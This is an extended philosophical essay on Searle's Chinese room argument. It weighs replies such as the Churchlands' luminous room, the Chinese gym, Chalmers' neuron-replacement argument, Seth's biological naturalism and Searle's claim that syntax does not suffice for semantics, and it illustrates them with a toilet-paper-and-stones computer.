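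Maxwell could say that the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The critic would say that speed is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything light requires on Maxwell's theory. In a sense the critic is right, because the room is full of radiation of the same kind as light. But the radiation is too weak for anyone to see, and its waves are too long. If the man waves the magnet once a second, the waves are 300,000 kilometers long, most of the distance to the moon, whereas human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimeter.

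The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected the step-by-step symbol programs of their day to fail for practical reasons, such as slowness at recognizing objects. But they deny that imagining the room and noticing that it seems "semantically dark" can show whether symbol manipulation could produce understanding. They think that answering that question takes research, as it did with light.

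Searle answered that the comparison fails because the theory of light is about physical causes, while formal symbols have no physical powers except to bring about the next step when the machine is running. Physicists therefore have nothing more to discover about 0s and 1s. The hardware does have physical powers. His own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as well. But then the hardware would be responsible, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter. He also accused the Churchlands of mistaking his target, which was the claim that a suitably programmed computer must think, not that it might turn out to.

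This is a fair defense of Searle's view of programs, but it gives little support to the claim that the toilet-paper computer understands nothing. Showing that symbols differ from magnets doesn't make people's reaction to the stones any more reliable than the critic's reaction to the dark room. A different disanalogy helps him more. Maxwell had equations relating the speed of the magnet to the length of the waves, so he could say exactly why the room looked dark and what would change if the man moved the magnet faster. Nobody has a comparable theory of how more symbols, or faster ones, would turn into understanding, so the reply that the machine is only too slow still lacks an explanation to support it.

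The Churchlands had argued that networks of simple units working in parallel, as neurons do, escape Searle's argument because they don't work by following rules for symbols. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and act as the units of such a network. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean. The Churchlands answered that no neuron understands English either, and that a gym on the scale of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If someone did build one and copied every pathway faithfully, they thought it would be sensible to start by assuming that it could think, though they didn't guarantee it.

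That is a better reason than most in this dispute, because it appeals to the gym's likeness to the one kind of thing that everybody agrees can think, and doesn't presuppose that programs are enough. But it doesn't defend strong AI, because it relies on that likeness rather than on the program. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have a mind because of its size and complexity, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation, since one man working alone can do any computation that the gym does. The woman with her roll can do any of those computations too, so anyone who thinks that the gym would understand and the roll would not has to say what the gym has besides its program.

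### People who think it would understand

Some philosophers accept that a mind could come about in this way. John Haugeland says that Searle, in following the rules, is merely implementing another mind, which would understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers suggests that we might regard the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". On his view, the operator only helps the steps happen, so what the operator is conscious of makes no difference. Their claims about the man and his rule book should apply equally to the woman and her stones.

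The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that if a system shows every sign of understanding Chinese, it understands Chinese. Marginal Revolution's *The Chinese Room Thinks* (2022) agrees and calls the opposite reaction a failure of imagination. The post defends the Turing test, in which a judge has a typed conversation without knowing whether the other party is a person or a machine, by comparing it to judging "orchestra players behind a silk screen". But a screen is fair at an audition because the orchestra is hiring people for how they sound. Searle claims that there is more to understanding than the answers a system gives, so the comparison assumes that he is wrong.

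The success of language models has made this line more popular. According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, they have fatally undermined the Chinese room. Better answers alone can't do that, because Searle assumed perfect answers from the beginning. Marginal Revolution makes the more modest point that a difference in kind between people and computers was easier to imagine when computers produced stilted text. That is plausible, but it is a reason to distrust everybody's reactions. A language model's computation consists of arithmetic, so the woman could carry it out on her roll, given enough time. People who picture the fluent answers on a screen are inclined to say that the program understands, and people who picture the stones are inclined to deny it, although the program is the same.

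Searle does have a reason that doesn't depend on what anyone pictures. He admitted in 1980 that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we then learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he argued, we would give up the belief because we no longer needed it. The table accounts for every move of every stone, so nobody needs to suppose the roll understands anything.

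But the chemistry of nerve cells may similarly account for every movement of a human body. Searle can say that each of us knows from our own case that brains produce thoughts, and that other people and animals have brains made of similar stuff. That gives us evidence for minds in brains, and we have no such evidence for toilet paper. But to offer the roll as something that runs the program and has no mental states, Searle needs evidence that it doesn't understand, not just a lack of evidence that it does.

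Searle's opponents also have trouble making their case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer argued in a 2009 paper that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question. He thinks a more careful version succeeds because there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. Searle would deny that such worlds exist, and even if Shaffer is right, the sufficiency thesis requires more than a possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the debate inconclusive. It has also been hostile. Searle said his critics were in the grip of an ideology, and Hofstadter called Searle's argument a "religious diatribe against AI".

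Searle denies that the roll understands because he thinks brains have powers that paper and stones lack, as another of his exchanges with Hofstadter and Dennett shows. In their example, the connections between a Chinese-speaking woman's neurons no longer work, and a tiny, lightning-fast demon in her head makes each connection at the right moment. Hofstadter and Dennett thought that Searle's view of this case committed him to the systems reply. In The New York Review of Books, Searle agreed that she would obviously understand Chinese, provided that the demon fully restored the powers of her brain. He denied that this conceded anything, because the systems reply would allow a system made of any substance to have a mind. His answer is consistent, but it means that he doesn't require the one who carries out the steps to understand anything.

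## What Searle means by the right kind of stuff

Searle's answer about the demon depends on what the brain's causal powers are, but he never lists them. He could hardly have listed them in 1980, because nobody knew then, or knows now, how nerve cells produce a thought.

### A trivial claim and a bold one

Searle holds that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a "trivial" consequence of his view. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he made the same claim about consciousness and hoped it would sound tautological. If brains cause consciousness, anything else that causes it must have at least an equivalent power to do so. He also denied ever holding that having transistors instead of neurons prevents a computer from being conscious.

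Understood this way, the claim doesn't exclude stones. A stove that boils a liter of water as fast as a kettle must have at least the kettle's power to heat water, but that doesn't show that wood is the wrong fuel. The claim also doesn't rule out the reply that the toilet paper computer gets the brain's powers by running the right program.

Searle needs a stronger claim to exclude the toilet-paper computer. He writes that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on "the specific biochemistry of its origins". That claim might be false, so it can't follow from a tautology. His best reason for applying it to stones comes from the Chinese room. If no program is enough for intentionality, stones lying on paper could have it only because of their physical properties, which seem unlikely to produce it. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes the claim about programs.

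In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a commentary printed alongside Searle's article, Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) asked whether the right kind of stuff was neurons, protein molecules, carbon atoms or something smaller still. He argued that a machine built from the wrong stuff could simulate whichever level Searle chose. He also pointed out that the English speaker who memorizes the Chinese rules has a brain made of the right stuff and yet, according to Searle, understands no Chinese. Pylyshyn concluded that the stuff can't be what matters.

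That conclusion doesn't follow, because Searle thinks the right stuff is necessary for understanding Chinese but not sufficient. Many people with brains don't understand Chinese. Pylyshyn's question about the level is harder to answer, and Searle left it to science.

### What else might think

Searle allowed for more materials than his remark about stuff suggests. He accepted that Martians and machines with artificial neurons might think, and in Scientific American (1990) he wrote that it might be possible, for all we know, to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In the same article, he called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs".

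Some people at Berkeley had told Searle that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires, and that these devices would be artificial intelligence. He called this the many mansions reply. His only objection was that it changed the subject from strong AI, which had interested him because it was a precise claim about programs. If "artificial intelligence" means whatever artificially produces thought, there is no longer a definite claim to test.

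Searle calls the question about Martians empirical because he thinks only investigation can show what a given material can do. But it is hard to see what the investigators would look for. He attributes mental states to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise and because their bodies are made of stuff like ours. With a Martian, we would have only its behavior to go on. To learn whether the Martian really thinks, a biologist would have to find out what its brain has in common with a human one, despite their different chemistry.

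Any description of that common feature would have to be abstract enough to fit both brains, and functionalists say that what thinking creatures share is abstract in this way. Searle can reply that the common feature need not be a program. Gasoline and hydrogen engines share a physical process in which hot gas pushes a piston, and writing down the right symbols doesn't produce that process.

Searle later named his position biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth summarizes it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) as the view that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of lower-level states of the brain. Searle's favorite comparison was with the liquidity of water. No single molecule is liquid, but the behavior of the molecules makes the water liquid, and its liquidity is not an additional substance. Many people now use "biological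 naturalism" for the view that only living things can be conscious, which goes further than Searle did.

### Fires, milk and sums

Searle wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighborhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us all drenched. Nor does anyone expect a program that simulates lactation to produce milk. He thought that people who expect understanding from a simulation of understanding are confusing simulation with duplication. A simulation needs only the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, while duplicating a thing requires reproducing what causes it.

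A perfect simulation of something is sometimes, but not always, an instance of it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds and multiplies. A computer simulating an old Atari console lets people play the console's games. Seth, who doubts that programs can be conscious, grants that computers play chess, or a version of it, without understanding it as people do.

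Fire is a chemical reaction, and milk contains fat and protein. But the rules determine what counts as a chess move, so people can play with bottle caps or by mail. A good enough simulation of thinking is thinking if thinking is like chess in this respect, but not if it is like milk. Seth points out that a simulation is certain to reproduce a process only if computation is sufficient for that process. The two sides disagree about whether computation is sufficient for thought, so the examples can't settle the dispute.

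Pylyshyn thought lactation was an especially poor example. Milk is a substance with a certain chemical makeup, and he asked whether Searle thought intentionality was also a substance, one that a chemist could detect by titrating brain tissue. He added that people could make synthetic milk by a process very different from a mammal's. Searle's comparison with liquidity doesn't treat intentionality as a substance, but there is no check for intentionality like tilting a glass to see whether the water in it is liquid.

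Searle applied his argument even to arithmetic. A computer asked for two plus two prints "4", he wrote, but it has no idea that "4" means four. Ten years later he insisted that the difference between simulation and duplication is as great for arithmetic as for feeling angst, and that the computer "doesn't even get started".

Searle and his critics may mean different things by adding. The woman who turns two stones into four has doubled a number well enough for a shopkeeper, who only wants a reliable total, but Searle would also require her to know what the stones stand for. He is right that doubling in his sense takes more than producing the correct total. But his reason is that the symbols mean nothing to the machine, and the comparison with fires doesn't support that.

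Another reply is that a simulated rainstorm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth rejects this because it presupposes that a simulated person can feel anything. He is right, but insisting that the simulated person would feel nothing also assumes an answer.

### Products of the brain

Searle's remaining objection to the slogan of strong AI was that a computer doesn't produce its program as the brain produces mental states. This is true, since a programmer writes the program, and it exists on paper before any machine runs it. But a supporter of strong AI can compare the mind to a running program. The woman's first twelve moves of the doubling program leave one of her original stones and two new ones on the roll. Her moves produce that arrangement, and a machine's operation produces the states of a running program in the same sense. Searle would say that these are not mental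 states, but he needs a different reason for saying so.

Daniel Dennett questioned whether the brain is the right place to look for understanding, claiming that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as insisting that "I digest pizza" while denying that the stomach does. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that the comparison depends on the verb. A stomach digests pizza, but it doesn't eat or enjoy it. If understanding is more like enjoying than digesting, no part of a person does it, and examining a lump of tissue is no better a way to find it than examining a heap of stones. Dennett's point makes it harder to think of intentionality as something that one kind of tissue gives off, but it doesn't show that the material is irrelevant, because someone who enjoys a pizza still needs a working body.

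Searle thought his opponents could ignore the brain only because they were dualists without knowing it. He reported that many AI researchers were shocked by his suggestion that human mental phenomena might depend on the physical and chemical properties of human brains. If a mind is a program, he argued, the brain is just one of indefinitely many things that could run it. A "Cartesian mental substance", an immaterial soul of the kind Descartes believed in, would do equally well. Searle granted that strong AI does not divide the world into two substances, as Descartes did, but he called it Cartesian because it denies any intrinsic connection between what is mental about the mind and the actual properties of the brain.

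Putnam had already conceded part of this in 1967, when he noted that his theory was compatible with the existence of souls. But a theory can allow for souls without requiring them, and a supporter of strong AI can hold that programs only ever run on something physical. Similarly, saying that sound doesn't need air, because it also travels through water and steel, doesn't make someone a dualist about sound. Searle would say that the brains of thinking Martians must share a physical power with ours, whereas two realizations of a program need only share a pattern. Two materialists could disagree about which of these thinking requires.

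### One neuron at a time

Pylyshyn thought Searle's view had an astonishing consequence. Suppose surgeons gradually replace the cells in a woman's brain with computer chips, and each chip responds to every input with the same output as the cell it replaces. Her muscles receive the same signals, so she goes on talking exactly as before. But if intentionality depends on what the brain is made of, Pylyshyn argued, she will in all likelihood eventually stop meaning anything by what she says. Other people will still hear words, but to her they will be noises that the chips make her produce.

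Searle allows that chips might have the brain's powers, so he doesn't have to accept that this outcome would happen. But he must accept that it could, because he denies that matching inputs and outputs guarantees anything about meaning. Pylyshyn presented this possibility as incredible but didn't show that it was impossible.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, developed the replacement story into a detailed argument about consciousness rather than intentionality. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, specified by the number of parts, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons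 is probably fine enough. He claims only that exceptions are very unlikely to be possible under the actual laws of nature, not that they are inconceivable.

The argument starts from the assumption that the principle is false and that a silicon copy of Chalmers, called Robot, has no experiences. A series of systems runs from Chalmers to Robot, all with the same organization and each with a few more chips than the last. Each watches a basketball game and exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms. Since Chalmers has vivid experiences and Robot has none, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually along the series.

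If experience vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers says that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that. If experience fades, then a system somewhere in the middle, which he calls Joe, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red. Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red, and judges that they look that way to him, because his organization hasn't changed. He is rational and paying attention, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience doesn't fade at all, in which case Robot is conscious.

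In a second argument, he imagines a silicon backup for up to a tenth of his brain, with a switch that puts either the backup or the original neurons in control. If the two gave him different experiences, his experience of the apple on his desk could change from red to blue and back as he flipped the switch. He would not notice the change, because his organization would stay the same.

Chalmers then extends the argument to paper. Tiny people, rather than chips, could replace the neurons. One of them could gradually take over the others' jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part. He thinks the system would still have experiences if the brain's causal organization survived, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper". Stones on sheets of toilet paper could serve as the marks. This is a better defense of the toilet-paper computer than most, because it doesn't depend on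 anyone imagining the stones thinking. But it covers only a computer that preserves the causal organization of a brain, not every computer that gives the right answers.

Searle had discussed gradual replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described several possible outcomes. In one, the chips keep the patient's mental life going. In another, which Chalmers quotes, the patient's conscious experience shrinks while his behavior stays the same. During an eye test, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening to him, but he can't tell anyone.

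Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could support this knowledge. The remaining neurons work exactly as before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips support the new belief. The patient's thoughts would have to change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie" without any change in how his brain works. Chalmers says that only a very strong dualist could accept this. Searle had accused his own opponents of dualism in roughly the same way.

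This is a good answer to the story of the trapped patient, but Searle could give up that story and accept Joe instead. Ned Block objects, in a 2019 work that Seth cites, that the whole argument begs the question, because if the material matters, replacing it does change the patient's experience. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. Doing the operation wouldn't settle the question either. Chalmers predicts that he would report no difference after the switch, but admits that this would not be proof. A doubter will say that the chips would produce the same report whether or not the experience had changed.

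The argument is also harder to use for intentionality. Joe is a strange case because his judgments are false, and Chalmers assumes that Joe keeps his judgments as long as he keeps his functional organization. Searle denies that organization is enough for a system to judge anything. On his view, Joe's judgments might lose their content as the chips go in, and judgments that aren't about anything can't be false. Using the argument to prove that Robot has beliefs would therefore be circular, because it already assumes that functional organization is enough for Joe to make judgments.

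It is also unclear whether a chip could do a neuron's job. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that nitric oxide, a chemical neurons use for signaling, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. He also cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that some nerve impulses help protect the cell that fires them from a build-up of damaging chemicals. The neuron therefore fires partly to stay alive, whereas a chip that copied its firing would have no such chemicals to clear away.

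Chalmers anticipated such worries. His principle applies only to copies, and if silicon can't reproduce what neurons do, no silicon copy exists. But this makes the principle less useful to strong AI. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the only possible conscious systems are made of neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the required organization. Searle could therefore be right that stones are the wrong stuff even if organization is what counts, as Chalmers claims.

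### Whether minds need living matter

Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieves pain before John Vane discovered in 1971 that it works by blocking the production of chemicals called prostaglandins. Even before then, they could correctly say that aspirin had the causal power to relieve pain. This gave them a reason to look for a mechanism, but it didn't tell them which other drugs would work. They had to find that out by trying the drugs on people in pain.

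Searle can reasonably say that something about the brain, which he calls its "causal powers," produces thoughts, but he doesn't know what it is. Similarly, before 1971, people knew that aspirin relieved pain but not how. They could still test whether another substance relieved pain, whereas nobody knows how to test whether a computer made of toilet paper and stones has thoughts. Until Searle knows what the brain's causal powers are, he can't say that the computer lacks them, unless he relies on his argument that programs are not enough to produce thoughts.

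Some researchers are now trying to identify the causal powers, at least for consciousness. Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He points out that engineers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any machine that runs it properly. Brains evolved without any need for this separation. In a brain, the firing of cells, the chemicals around them and the growth of new connections constantly affect one another, and Seth doubts that anyone can separate a program from this biology.

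Seth also has a positive argument, which starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they fail. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them in order to regulate the body. For example, a brain that anticipates a fall in blood pressure can prevent it. Seth suggests that emotions, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive, come from this kind of regulation. Even a single cell has to keep rebuilding its own parts, whereas a computer, like a car factory, produces something other than itself. He concludes that what a living system does can't be separated from what it is.

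If Seth is right, a brain differs from the paper-and-stones machine in a definite way. A brain is damaged within minutes without oxygen, but the woman can leave her roll on the floor for a year and pick up where she stopped, because the program depends only on the order of her moves. Some of the stones might stand for blood pressure, but nothing she does with them helps keep the roll in existence.

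It doesn't follow that consciousness requires any of this. Every known conscious thing is alive, but that could be because only evolution has made conscious things so far. Seth thinks it is easier to defend the claim that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living systems than the claim that consciousness depends on living material. He doesn't insist that the material be carbon-based, and he leaves open what counts as alive.

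His critics have focused on this gap. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes the view seriously but replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic challenges Seth's use of the free energy principle, one of his main supports, which says that living things persist by keeping their prediction errors low. The critic argues that anyone who accepts this principle should think it more likely that language models are conscious.

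Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) is more cautious. He distinguishes a role from its realizer, the mechanism that fills the role. A wine glass and a cracker are both fragile because they break when struck, but different physical structures make them break. Computational functionalists assume that consciousness is like fragility, so that anything with the right role has it. Block says the mechanism might matter too. His distinction is a good reason not to take functionalism for granted, but to rule out a conscious computer made of paper and stones, he would also have to show that the mechanism does matter and that this computer lacks the right one.

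Experts disagree about whether and when AI could be conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel lists Searle, Seth and Block among those who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. He also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

All of this concerns consciousness, which Seth explicitly separates from intelligence. He thinks computers can have at least some forms of intelligence. Even if he and Block are right, their work would not show that the roll has no thoughts about anything unless such thoughts require consciousness, as Searle believed.

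## From the examples to the principle that syntax does not suffice for semantics

Searle's examples persuade only readers who share his reaction to them. In 1990 he restated the argument in Scientific American as a short proof with no rooms, stones or water pipes in its premises. If the proof is sound, its conclusion holds whether or not readers find it absurd that a computer made of toilet paper and stones could think.

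### Three axioms

Searle calls the premises axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. If syntax were sufficient for semantics, anything with the right syntax would also have semantics. If it were constitutive, having semantics would just be having that syntax. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, but Searle needs it only for his claims about causal powers.

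The proof works only if axiom 1 means that a program specifies nothing but syntax. Searle means this, since he says that the symbols can stand for anything the programmer or user wants. He describes axiom 2 as a reminder of something obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

Some critics told Searle that semantics is a prescientific illusion and that brains only shuffle symbols too. Rejecting axiom 2 would block the proof, but it wouldn't save strong AI, because if nobody has thoughts about anything, no program can produce them either. Most of the dispute has therefore been about axiom 3.

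### One belief in many shapes, one shape with many meanings

Axiom 3 grew out of Searle's 1980 contrast between the form of a program and the content of a belief, which people can express in many different sentences. This contrast isn't enough to establish the axiom. A supporter of strong AI can reply that many different programs would each produce the belief that it is raining, just as several different keys may open one lock, so that no particular key is necessary but each is sufficient. Searle needs the reverse case, in which the symbols' shapes and the rules stay the same while the meaning changes.

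The paper-and-stones machine provides one. Suppose the woman looks at two sheets and puts a stone on a third only if both of them hold stones. She has four possible cases to deal with:

| First sheet | Second sheet | Third sheet | If a stone means "true" | If a stone means "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stone | stone | stone | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| stone | bare | bare | true, false → false | false, true → true |
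| bare | stone | bare | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| bare | bare | bare | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If a stone means "true", the third sheet means "true" only when both of the others do, so the rule computes AND. If a stone means "false", the third sheet means "true" when at least one of the others does, so the same rule computes OR.

If the first sheet records whether Anna is at home and the second whether Ben is, then the third sheet shows whether both are at home on the first reading, and whether at least one of them is on the second. The woman cannot tell which of these she is working out by watching her own hands, however long she watches.

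Her doubling program has the same feature, even if everybody agrees that the stones stand for numbers. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, takes an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who noticed that textbooks use different conventions for writing numbers on a Turing machine's tape. Some use *n* strokes to stand for *n*, while others use *n* + 1, so that a single stroke stands for zero. When the woman turns two stones into four, she has turned 2 into 4 by the first convention and 1 into 3 by the second. Her program therefore computes 2*n* under the first convention and 2*n* + 1 under the second.

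Some philosophers take cases like these to show that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. If they are right, axiom 1 must be stated carefully, because "this machine computes AND" would already be a statement about meaning. But Searle can describe the program as just a rule about stones. Dewhurst defends this kind of description in *Individuation Without Representation*, arguing that we can tell a computer's digits apart without asking what they represent.

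### Where the stones get their meaning

In practice, somebody decides what the stones mean. If the woman's employer wants to know whether both Anna and Ben are at home, he tells his assistant to put down a stone for "yes", and he reads the result the same way. The stones have derived intentionality, because they are about Anna and Ben only through what the employer and his assistant have in mind. Searle thought that all the intentionality computers appear to have is of this kind and lies in the minds of the people who program and use them. He also wrote that a computer isn't really manipulating symbols, because its symbols "don't symbolize anything".

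Critics objected that the man in the room is handling Chinese characters, which have meanings whether or not he knows them. Searle agreed that the characters have meaning, but said it depends on the Chinese speakers outside the room. He called the meaning of a thought intrinsic, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation.

Rapaport thinks that someone can do a thing without knowing it, and that the man in the room does understand Chinese. He recalls that the first time he used a spreadsheet, his teaching assistant told him to type numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He did so without knowing that he was adding the numbers. Rapaport compares the man in the room to the character in Molière who discovers that he has been speaking prose for more than forty years.

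The spreadsheet example supports Searle more than Rapaport. The typing counted as adding because the assistant, like everyone else who uses spreadsheets, takes the numerals to stand for numbers. That interpretation can turn typing into adding, but the people outside the room can't make anyone inside it understand Chinese by interpreting the answers as Chinese.

### Whether the third axiom begs the question

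Churchland and Churchland replied in the same issue that axiom 3 might be true, but that Searle couldn't claim to know it. Classical AI was a bet that the right "internal dance of syntactic elements", properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the mental states that people have. Axiom 3 rules this out. They thought the axiom carried "90 percent of the weight" of Searle's conclusion and was almost identical to it.

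When a conclusion follows from its premises in two steps, the premises must already contain most of its content, so this is a fault only if Searle has no independent support for the axiom. He says that the Chinese room demonstrated it, which brings back the problem of inferring what a whole system understands from what one man in it understands. He also says that the axiom is true by definition at one level, and elsewhere he calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not the same as semantics and not sufficient for it.

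The claim that syntax differs from semantics is separate from the claim that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Being a cat is different from being a mammal, for example, but it is sufficient for being one. Definitions can establish that "syntax" and "semantics" mean different things, but not whether something with enough syntax will always have semantics.

In his remaining argument, Searle supposes that Chinese thoughts really are going on in the room, and asks what makes them Chinese. The programmers spoke Chinese, but suppose the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves. A woman looking in the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Searle asks whether the room is now producing Chinese meanings, chess meanings or both, and says there is no limit to the interpretations people could assign.

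The possible interpretations are limited if they have to make sense. In another of Rescorla's examples, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers prints 5 when a user types 115 and 20. A user who counts in base 13 would take the same inputs to be 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, and would conclude that the program had made a mistake. Likewise, someone who read the hamburger answers as chess moves would probably find most of them illegal.

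Jerry Fodor, following Georges Rey, imagined a simulation of the Six-Day War and a chess program that match step by step, but he stipulated the match. One of the real cases Rapaport mentions is a method for analyzing X-ray data that, after a few changes, also solves Sudoku puzzles. Still, Searle needs only one rival reading that fits equally well to show that the rules don't settle the meaning, and the AND/OR rule has one.

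A more serious difficulty is that someone could also assign chess moves to the firing of neurons in a Chinese woman's brain. She would still be thinking about her lunch, because other people's interpretations don't change her thoughts. If a program did produce thoughts, their content wouldn't depend on the person at the window either. So rival readings don't prove that a system has no meanings of its own, but they do mean that a supporter of strong AI has to say what makes one reading correct, using only the symbols and the rules. Nobody can do this for the AND/OR rule, because swapping "true" and "false" leaves every move the same.

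### Recipes and cakes

David Chalmers accused Searle of a different mistake. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he parodied the proof: recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The parody goes wrong where it moves from the recipe to the baking. A recipe is a text, and no text is crumbly, but a baker who follows it uses an oven and makes something crumbly. A program is also a text, or something that a text can express. When a machine runs it, the machine's physical parts act on one another. Axiom 1 is true of the program on the page, whereas strong AI is a claim about what happens when the program runs. To reach his conclusion, Searle has to show that running the program adds nothing that could produce a mind.

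Searle could repeat what he told the Churchlands, that a machine gets its physical powers from its hardware and not from its program. A cake recipe specifies flour and eggs, so a cook who mixed toilet paper and stones in the same order would not be following it. A program does not specify what the machine running it is made of, so it can guarantee only what all machines running it have in common.

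But a program's realizations do share a pattern of cause and effect. Chalmers thinks that minds depend on this pattern, and he defended that view with his argument about replacing neurons one at a time. So Searle needs a revised axiom 3, according to which no pattern of causes is sufficient for semantics, whatever has the pattern. This might be true, but it isn't true by definition, and pointing out that syntax differs from semantics doesn't support it. The parody therefore shows that the 1990 proof has a gap, but not that its conclusion is false.

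Part of what syntax lacks might come from the program's environment. Rapaport describes another recipe, an example of Carol Cleland's, that tells the cook to make hollandaise sauce by mixing eggs and oil. On Earth the result is a smooth sauce. Suppose that on the moon the same mixing produces only a mess. The lunar cook has followed every instruction correctly, so whether she makes a sauce depends on where she is. If meaning depends on setting in the same way, a program might have it in one place and lack it in another.

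### More symbols inside the machine

Rapaport has spent decades defending the opposite view, that syntax can suffice for semantics. In *Implementation is semantic interpretation* (2005), he defines syntax as the study of relations among symbols, and semantics as the study of relations between symbols and whatever gives them their meanings. He argues that when the symbols and whatever gives them their meanings are inside one system, the relation between them is also a relation among symbols, which a program can compute. He calls this syntactic semantics.

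His example is a brain that perceives the world. Some of its neurons fire in response to objects outside, and others stand for concepts. The firing of the concept neurons can serve as the meaning of the firing of the others, but both happen in one head and differ only in what the neurons do. If a system has no other symbols to give its symbols meaning, he says, it has to understand them in terms of themselves.

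One stretch of the toilet paper roll might hold coded words, another might hold coded photographs, and a third might pair the word for rain with the photographs of rain. The woman can look up the right photograph for any word by moving and comparing stones.

Searle's article contains a reply to this idea. He says that information about how to interpret its symbols wouldn't help the computer, because it would only give the computer "more symbols". Rapaport can answer that a brain likewise has only more neurons. We can think about rain even though we can't compare our thoughts with the weather independently of our own minds.

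That is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding requires a direct view of the world. But in Rapaport's own example, some neurons correspond to objects because those objects made them fire, which is a fact about causes outside the system. The roll needs a similar outside cause. The woman would make the same moves if the coded pictures had come from photographs of snow, or from no photographs at all. Pairing words with pictures determines which stones go with which, but the pictures are about rain because of where they came from.

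### A roll with cameras

Defenders of the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk around, hammer nails, eat and drink. They thought such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding.

The AND/OR rule shows what cameras could add. Suppose a mechanism drops a stone on the first sheet whenever a camera detects rain, and on the second whenever another camera detects a flag flapping. The woman applies her rule, and if she puts a stone on the third sheet, a motor closes a skylight.

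A stone on the first sheet now correlates with rain, whatever her employer takes it to mean. If he says that it stands for dry weather, he is wrong. The OR reading survives only in a harmless form, in which a bare first sheet means that it is dry, a bare second sheet means that it is calm, and a bare third sheet means that it is dry or calm. This is the same code as the one in which a stone on the third sheet means that it is wet and windy. Nobody can now read the stones as a report on whether Anna and Ben are at home, unless the weather happens to match their movements.

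Philosophers disagree about how much of this has to do with meaning. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes the same gate in two settings. Reading it as an OR gate explains the device's movements in one setting, and reading it as an AND gate explains them in the other. Frances Egan answers, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the relevant outside facts are about causes, not representation. She calls representational content a "gloss". If she is right, the wiring fully explains why the skylight closes, and saying that the stones mean "rain" is only a convenient way to describe the wiring. This would count against the idea that adding cameras could turn the stones into thoughts.

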